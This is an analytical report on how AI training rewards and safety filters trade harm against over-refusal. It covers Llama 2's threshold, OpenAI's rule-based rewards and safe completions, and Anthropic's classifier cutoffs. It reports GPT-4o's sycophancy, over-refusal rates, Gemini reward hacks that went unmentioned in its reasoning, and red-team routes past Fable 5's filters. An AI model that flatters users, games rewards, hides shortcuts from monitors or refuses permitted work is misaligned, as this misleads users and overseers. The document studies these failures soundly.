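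*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fit the same curve to methods that train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares replacing the reference model at intervals with gradually lowering β. Replacing the reference worked better, although in theory the two should reach the same optimum, as in the example of four rounds at β = 1. The formula for the optimum therefore doesn't fully predict the result of a real training run.

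### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A small KL divergence is weak protection if the reward model occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose the reference model gives some absurd answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly awards it 10,000 points. A model that gives this answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10 points. The KL divergence rises by only about 0.006 nats, because the other 99.9% of answers stay the same. At β = 1, the penalty is about 0.006 points, which is far too small to offset the 10-point gain.

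In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this for reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, some models have arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the original model close to zero, but are no more useful than the original. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

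More reassuringly, they also proved that lowering β improves the model without limit if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true quality, and if that quality has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would overrate. The best example they found scored only about 2 points above average and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence. They couldn't search every possible text, so worse examples may exist.

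Those tests make the catastrophic case look unlikely for the two models, but they don't show that the reassuring result holds. Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall under conditions that were probably similar, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened because errors and quality are related in practice. The same feature can make an answer bad and earn it an undeserved high score.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, which is one argument for rules like *DAPO*'s, where no answer can score more than 1 point. A cap has a drawback when large differences matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

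### Staying close to an imitation

The reference model usually imitates people whom the developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the KL penalty is much less reliable with an imitation as the reference than with the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out behavior that those people would never show, so it has to give that behavior some probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify.

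The proof covers an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favors simple ones. After any event that has never happened before, some way of acting earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. How close depends mainly on how short a description of the event and the reward can be, not on how safely the people it imitates behaved. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

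No real model is such an imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment. A language model played a teacher talking to a student and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The reference was Mixtral, an open model without chatbot training, which also played the student. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

A fixed KL weight didn't work. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The researchers switched to a hard limit on the KL divergence for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

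With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

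Silence is a mild harm. A budget of 20 nats is large, since making a 0.1% likely answer certain takes only 6.9 nats. Spread over the conversation, it comes to less than 0.08 nats per token, which looks small, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL instead. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the drift per token was lower.

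### When the penalty does protect

The KL penalty is most useful when developers trust the reference model and don't know where the reward model is wrong. It discourages everything the reference model rarely does, including failures nobody has imagined, while a harm penalty works only on harms that someone has thought to score. Despite their criticism, Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence better than another common measure of distance, because a model with a finite KL divergence from the reference model won't do anything the reference model would never do.

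The protection is weaker for answers that are merely rare. The table below gives the highest share a harmful answer could reach on a single prompt, calculated from the definition of KL divergence.

| KL divergence | Reference model gives the answer once in 1,000 times | Once in a billion times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 6% |

These are worst cases, in which all of the model's drift goes toward the harmful answer. They also apply to a single prompt, while the penalty in training applies to an average over many. With an average of 0.07 nats, the model's answer probabilities could be unchanged on 99 prompts out of 100, and the probability of a harmful answer on the remaining one could have risen from 0.1% to 100%.

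*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. That description seems fair. The penalty is useful when the faults are unknown, but how much protection it gives depends on β, the reward scale and the length of training, none of which specifies an acceptable amount of damage.

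### Inherited harm

All of this protection assumes the reference model is safe. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about which answers are good and the reward as evidence that updates it. If that prior is strong, overturning it takes strong evidence, even when it is wrong.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 2 points below the harmless one. The harmful share falls to 3.3% at β = 1, but only to 13% at β = 4. A developer who raised β from 1 to 4 as a precaution would get four times as many harmful answers. If the reward model scored both answers equally, the share would stay at 20% for any β above zero.

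The choice of reference model can matter more than the KL weight, β. Olmo 3's base model gave unsafe answers 13 times as often as the instruction-following version did after supervised training. With either one as the reference, a high enough β would keep a new model's rate of unsafe answers close to the reference's.

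## How is refusing weighed against helping during training?

A KL penalty treats harmful and harmless answers alike, so developers who want a chatbot to refuse some requests have to build that preference into the reward. They also have to discourage over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Meta balanced the two aims with a threshold in 2023. OpenAI used fitted weights in 2024 and a product of two scores in 2025.

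### Llama 2's threshold

Llama 2's training rewarded an answer for safety alone if its safety score was below 0.15 or its prompt was tagged as risky, and for helpfulness alone otherwise. It then applied the logit function, ln(x/(1 − x)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto all real numbers, to the chosen score x and rescaled the result.

Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. If its safety score is 0.16, its reward before rescaling is logit(0.9), or about 2.2. If its safety score is 0.14, the reward is logit(0.14), or about −1.8. Lowering the safety score from 0.16 to 0.14 crosses the threshold and reduces the reward by about four points, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.16 doesn't change the reward.

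On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score doesn't count, so a refusal and a careful, useful answer are compared only on safety. However, Meta mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training data. Touvron and colleagues found that this especially improved the model's accuracy in choosing between two safe answers.

The threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set. The missed 45% matter most on untagged prompts, where training ignores the safety score of any answer that reaches 0.15. Here is an example with two possible answers to the same prompt:

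| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if the prompt is untagged | Reward if the prompt is tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, missed by the threshold | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

Without the tag, training favors the unsafe answer. How often this could happen depends on how many risky prompts are tagged. If tags covered 90% of the prompts that draw unsafe answers, and the threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers on the rest, then 4.5% of all unsafe answers would be rewarded for helpfulness alone. If tags covered only half of those prompts, 22.5% would be. The threshold might catch a smaller share of unsafe answers on untagged prompts than on the test prompts, which annotators wrote to provoke unsafe answers, because the risk in an untagged prompt is probably less obvious.

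Touvron and colleagues report the precision and recall in one sentence beside the formula, without explaining why a recall of 0.55 was acceptable. They may have wanted to keep precision high, since a higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers but also replaced the helpfulness score with the safety score for more harmless ones.

The missed answers were probably less of a problem than one would expect from the recall, because Meta had also trained its helpfulness model on some safety comparisons. When annotators judged one answer to a safety prompt significantly better than another, the helpfulness model ranked the two the same way 89.9% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the safety model. Many unsafe answers that passed the threshold would therefore have received a low helpfulness score.

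Meta also measured false refusals, its term for over-refusals. It trained six versions of the model, keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varying the safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed level, but false refusals became more common, a change the helpfulness average didn't reflect. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Because the experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the threshold, it doesn't show the effect of a threshold other than 0.15.

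### Weights fitted to a ranking

Developers can rank answers from best to worst and have a program find weights that produce that ranking, instead of choosing the weights by hand. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this.

The method starts from two written policies. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and a behavior policy says how the model should respond to each kind. The model can comply, give a brief "hard" refusal, or give a "soft" refusal, such as an empathetic reply to someone asking about ways to self-harm. Mu and colleagues assume the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on these policies, and do not address how to design them. Their experiments used a simplified example policy.

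The researchers broke the desired behavior into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. Rules then ranked answers by the combination of statements that applied to them. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a short, polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, and both rank above an answer with forbidden content. For a harmless request, a helpful answer ranks above a refusal.

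The total reward adds these estimates, written φ, to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

There are 18 to 23 terms, depending on the kind of response the policy calls for. To find the weights w, the program compares pairs of answers and minimizes the average of

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

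The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a convincing scam email 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point. The rules then have to add at least 3 more points to the refusal than to the email. If a new helpfulness model gives them 6 and 2 points, the rules have to add at least 5 more, and an old weight worth 3 points would leave the scam email ahead. Refitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so the method addresses one objection to fixed coefficients, that a value suited to one model may fail on the next.

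Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One learned only from helpfulness data, one also learned from human ratings of safety, and one used rule-based rewards. The table shows their results converted into failure rates.

| Training | Unsafe answers, judged by people | Harmless requests refused, judged by people | Unsafe answers, automated test | Harmless requests refused, automated test |
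|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| With human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards over-refused a fifth as often as the one trained with human ratings, according to the human judges, but it gave more unsafe answers. The difference in unsafe answers was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where OpenAI's automated check found unsafe content in 4.0% of answers with rule-based rewards and 0.2% with human ratings. The table's 0.0% figure is less certain than it looks because only 70 of the prompts in that evaluation called for a hard refusal.

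To rank the models, the researchers combined the two success rates into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Rule-based rewards came first with 97.1, followed by helpfulness data only with 95.8 and human ratings with 91.7. The F1 score gives both rates equal weight, so the model trained only on helpfulness data, which gave unsafe answers 6.4% of the time, beat the model trained with human ratings, which gave none. The model with human ratings comes first in the human evaluation if a percentage point of unsafe answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a percentage point of over-refusals. On the automated test, the threshold is just over two.

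A proportion in the training data had an even larger effect. The first model OpenAI trained with human safety ratings got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The instructions had asked annotators for varied answers without specifying how many harmless prompts should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of those prompts did, so the data contained three times as many good examples of refusing as bad ones. The reward model learned to score unnecessary refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of its data. The researchers added refusals as bad examples to all the harmless prompts and retrained the model, which produced the version in the table.

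Changing the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for compliance also traded safety against over-refusal. Using a larger language model to judge the yes-or-no statements reduced over-refusals and left safety about the same.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for one with forbidden content. These weights generally led to more over-refusals than the fitted ones but could be safer. When they multiplied the hand-set weights by ten, the model was about as safe as the one trained with human ratings and over-refused much less. The fitting procedure doesn't aim for the safest weights, because it requires the same one-point lead whether the worse answer is preachy or explains how to kill someone. The ranking of answers also doesn't specify how often a worse answer may score higher than a better one.

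### Grading the answer by severity

Deciding whether to refuse based on the request works badly when harmless and malicious users ask for the same thing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse. When a user asked in neutral terms about igniting a material used in fireworks, o3 gave full technical details, but it refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

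Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the user's intent. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. For safety-related prompts, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows the content policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets something in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safer alternatives. The following scores are made up to show the effect:

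| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Partial instructions, a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Here the general explanation gets the highest reward. If its helpfulness score were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the minor violation would get the highest reward, even though the violation's own scores hadn't changed. How serious a violation can be and still get the highest reward therefore depends on how highly the helpfulness model scores the harmless alternatives.

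The reward also can't fall below zero, unlike a reward with a subtracted penalty. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of 1 and a probability p of being a severe violation, and is otherwise safe. It earns 1 − p on average, which is more than the general explanation earns as long as p is below 40%. If the only alternative were the bare refusal, the full answer would earn more as long as p was below 90%. In the earlier penalty example, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, the break-even probability was 5%. OpenAI's real scores may give much lower break-even probabilities than these invented ones, but grading by severity doesn't guarantee a low tolerance for severe harm.

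OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The model was previously supposed to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing and any that closely resembled them. What it may say now depends on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable procedure. It should still refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm.

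Yuan and colleagues tested the training method by training two matching models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. A reasoning model judged their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a four-point scale.

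Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%; the rest were ties. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

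GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence for the method.

The safe-completion model did worse than its matched counterpart in one category, giving slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. A reward graded by severity can lead to more small violations and fewer serious ones. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but the formula determines how many small violations offset a serious one only through the scores it gives individual answers, and it doesn't limit the number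 of either kind.

The main results don't include a separate over-refusal rate. A bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score, so fewer over-refusals would raise the average score on harmless prompts. That average rose slightly in the matched comparison, but better answers alone could have raised it.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives instead of just refusing. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model should refuse. These research methods don't reveal what reward formulas the leading commercial models of 2026 use.

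### A thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the shift.

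A developer can weaken a signal without changing its weight by giving weight to a competing signal. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. If the ratings' weight rises to 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither its weights nor the scores.

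The update went through several kinds of testing before release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health.
- A small group of users tried the update, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.
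- Expert testers talked to the model. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk for some time. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from users, and it released the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

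Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. OpenAI committed to blocking a release over these problems on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if user tests looked good.

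Before the update, OpenAI aimed to avoid sycophancy but had no measurement or limit for it at release, so a change in the rewards could make the model more sycophantic without causing it to fail any test. Under the new rule, OpenAI can stop a release because of sycophancy, but its account doesn't include a threshold for doing so.

The case can't show that the thumbs-up signal caused the problem, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison in which only that signal changed. It also doesn't prove that a stated limit would have prevented the release. Such a limit would have needed a test that could detect the behavior, and OpenAI said its existing tests weren't broad or deep enough.

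### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google had a different problem in a training run that it discussed in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

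Because the last two figures are shares of all hacks, they don't directly show how the number of silent hacks changed. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only slightly, from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop is measured in words, so much of it could come from the model mentioning hacks more briefly.

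If a hack gains g points and the model loses c points whenever its reasoning mentions the hack, the average gain from hacking is g − mc, where m is the probability of a mention. Training can avoid the penalty by making hacks rarer or by lowering m. Lowering m keeps the g points, so training favors hacking without mentioning it over honest work whenever the hack gains points.

The same run would look like a success or a failure depending on how Google worded a requirement. It would have shown a large improvement against a limit on how often the reasoning mentions hacks, but a worse result against a limit on the share of solutions that contain a hack, measured by inspecting the solutions. Neither limit would have prevented the mistake in setting up the penalty, but the second could have exposed the mistake's effect.

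Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the conclusion that the penalty made the model mention hacks less. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the 26% increase in suspicious features, since reward hacking can grow during training without one. Google analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures aren't an estimate of how often Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts from its users.

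## What does a safety classifier's cutoff let through?

Models still give some harmful answers after training, and developers rely on filters to catch some of them. Some harmful items score below a filter's cutoff and some harmless ones score above it, so lowering the cutoff catches more harm but also blocks more innocent users.

### From score to block

A filter like Anthropic's checks an answer at every token, so a long answer has more chances to trigger a block than a short one. If each token of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger a block, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.1% chance of being cut off, and a 10,000-token answer about 1%.

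*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this in a newer version of its filters. The company used a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity instead of its text. It trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so a single odd token is unlikely to trigger a block. The number of tokens averaged is another tuning parameter that affects which answers get through.

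The same system has two stages and therefore two cutoffs. The probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%, so about 99 in 100 of the exchanges sent to the larger classifier passed.

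Harmful exchanges that the probe misses never reach the larger classifier. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 93%. The probe's cutoff also determines most of the computing cost, because nearly all of that cost comes from running the larger classifier. An engineer who raises the cutoff to save money also lets more harmful exchanges through.

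### Weighing misses against blocked users

Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its developer can choose between two cutoffs.

| | Strict cutoff | Lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Malicious requests that pass | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |

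The strict cutoff stops 15 more malicious requests and blocks about 9,000 more innocent ones. It is the better choice if missing one malicious request is more than 600 times as bad as blocking one innocent request. The table doesn't measure how bad each error is. Precision doesn't help choose between the cutoffs either, since more than nine in ten blocked requests are innocent under both.

To choose a cutoff, the developer needs to estimate the harm caused by a missed request. Suppose one miss in a million leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. That averages 0.01 deaths per miss, or $116,000 at the US Department of Transportation's value of $11.6 million per death. The strict cutoff is then better as long as a block costs an innocent user less than about $193, which seems likely for most questions. If only one miss in a billion leads to such an attack, that threshold drops to 19 cents,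 and the lenient cutoff looks better. Both probabilities are invented, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand.

The developer also has to guess how many requests are malicious. If 1,000 of the million requests are malicious instead of 100, the strict cutoff is better when a miss is more than 60 times as bad as a block. If only one is malicious, a miss has to be more than 60,000 times as bad. A lower rate of malicious requests is therefore a good argument for giving vetted scientists a more lenient filter than the public, even if a miss would be equally harmful in both groups.

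What happens to a blocked user matters too. Suppose the system passes blocked requests to a weaker model, and suppose getting the weaker model's answer is a tenth as bad as getting none. One miss then has to be only 60 times as bad as losing an answer entirely for the strict cutoff to be better. (This ignores any harm that the weaker model does.)

Recall describes single requests, but a person planning an attack may make many. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, someone who tried 14 times would probably succeed at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can close the account of someone who keeps triggering the filter. But one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process has ten steps, the chance of getting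 detailed answers for all of them is 0.6%.

### Limits on blocked users

When Sharma and colleagues set the cutoffs for Anthropic's filters against chemical weapons, they stated limits for false positives. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could refuse at most 5% of the single-question conversations and at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer ones than with no filter. In OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal, it could refuse at most 5 percentage points more of the prompts than with no filter. Among the combinations of cutoffs that met these limits, they picked the one that caught the most attempts to obtain forbidden information.

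This procedure limits how many innocent users the filter may block and accepts whatever harm it misses, so its limit is not a safety requirement. A developer could set a safety requirement instead by limiting how much harm may pass and accepting the resulting number of blocked users. In the example above, a limit of 0.5% on the false positive rate selects the lenient cutoff, and a limit of ten missed requests selects the strict one.

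The resulting system refused over 95% of attempts of kinds absent from its training, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without filters. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

An earlier prototype, with rules covering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, was far stricter. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made the chatbot nearly useless as a product. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all ten target questions in reasonable detail. Sharma and colleagues then applied their improved method to the same rules. Refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded. The attackers had not had a chance to adapt to the new version, so the comparison favors it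 somewhat. Still, the gap is large enough to show that a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, while moving a cutoff only trades one for the other.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. They counted an attack as high-risk if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Refused on real traffic | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Found per 100,000 attempts |
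|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

A cutoff chosen on test data doesn't guarantee a particular refusal rate in use. The researchers calibrated the first two systems to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on real traffic one refused almost twice as many as the other.

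The rates in the last column don't settle whether the newest system is harder to break than the oldest. Because testers found only one attack on the newest system, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, which is above the oldest system's measured rate. Better evidence for the newest system is that nobody found an attack on it that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unfiltered model. Four attacks on the oldest system had done so. Both results describe how hard skilled testers found it to break the system, and neither can be converted into recall or a number of harmful answers per million requests.

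### Fable 5 at launch

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much stricter filters than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to vetted organizations. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Other filters covered attempts to copy the model's abilities and some AI-development work.

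Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8 in this way. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models also says that Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterward.

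The same document concludes, with significant uncertainty, that the model with its safeguards poses a catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons that is "low, but higher than for any previous model". The people who decided on the release were judging how much harm is acceptable. But they gave no number for "low", so no test result could show that a particular cutoff had failed to keep the risk low.

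On average, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average doesn't show how often they triggered for the users most affected. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the filters triggered in nearly all of them, the overall figure could still be under 5%, but a biology teacher would hardly ever get an answer from Fable 5.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, gives an idea of what such users experienced. The tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

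| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The tester used a coding tool that showed a block as an error message with no fallback answer, so a block could completely stop an automated task in that tool. With only fifteen questions per subject, the test shows that the filter blocked most school biology, but not that it was stricter on school biology than on virology.

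In the system card's test of harmless requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% when developers' software accessed it directly and 0.49% in Anthropic's chatbot. The requests covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, such as violence and child safety. The test counted refusals, which presumably didn't include requests that Opus 4.8 answered after a fallback. A reader who saw only the 0.01% figure would not know that Fable 5 hardly answered questions about biology.

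Anthropic expected the filters to frustrate people, and they did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), found it annoying that Fable 5 couldn't discuss its own system card, but defended the tradeoff. He argued that without the filters, the public would have had Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%, because it would not have received the unrestricted model. This argument is strong for the average user but weak for a biologist, who mostly got Opus even with the filters.

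### The cyber filter and the June suspension

For cybersecurity, Anthropic published more about what the filter caught. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on a web browser's code, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%). The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work before the block. These runs included no attempts to evade the filter. In a harder test, an automated attacker attempted short hacking tasks and could start again after each block. It completed 5% of them with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7.

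The system card also says that Anthropic did not think its cyber filters were perfect, but expected them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". People can check this expectation, which measures safety by an attacker's effort instead of by the share of harm caught. It is closer to a safety requirement than the word "low" is, but it doesn't define what counts as breaking the filter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. About two days later, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. Depending on what counts as a break, the filter either failed on the first day or was still working when the model launched.

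Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

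Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the behavior a borderline case. It said it sets its filters to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got requests within the margin past the filters but had not reached the dangerous abilities the filters are meant to block.

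The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cyber filter. The filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how much more. If the behavior was as harmless as Anthropic believed, the harm from a miss could hardly justify blocking more programmers. But this miss had taken Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. A miss can affect the developer very differently from the public, and a developer may well consider both effects when choosing its cutoffs.

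### The August change to the biology filter

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, Anthropic accepted that the filter would block many innocent users in the meantime.

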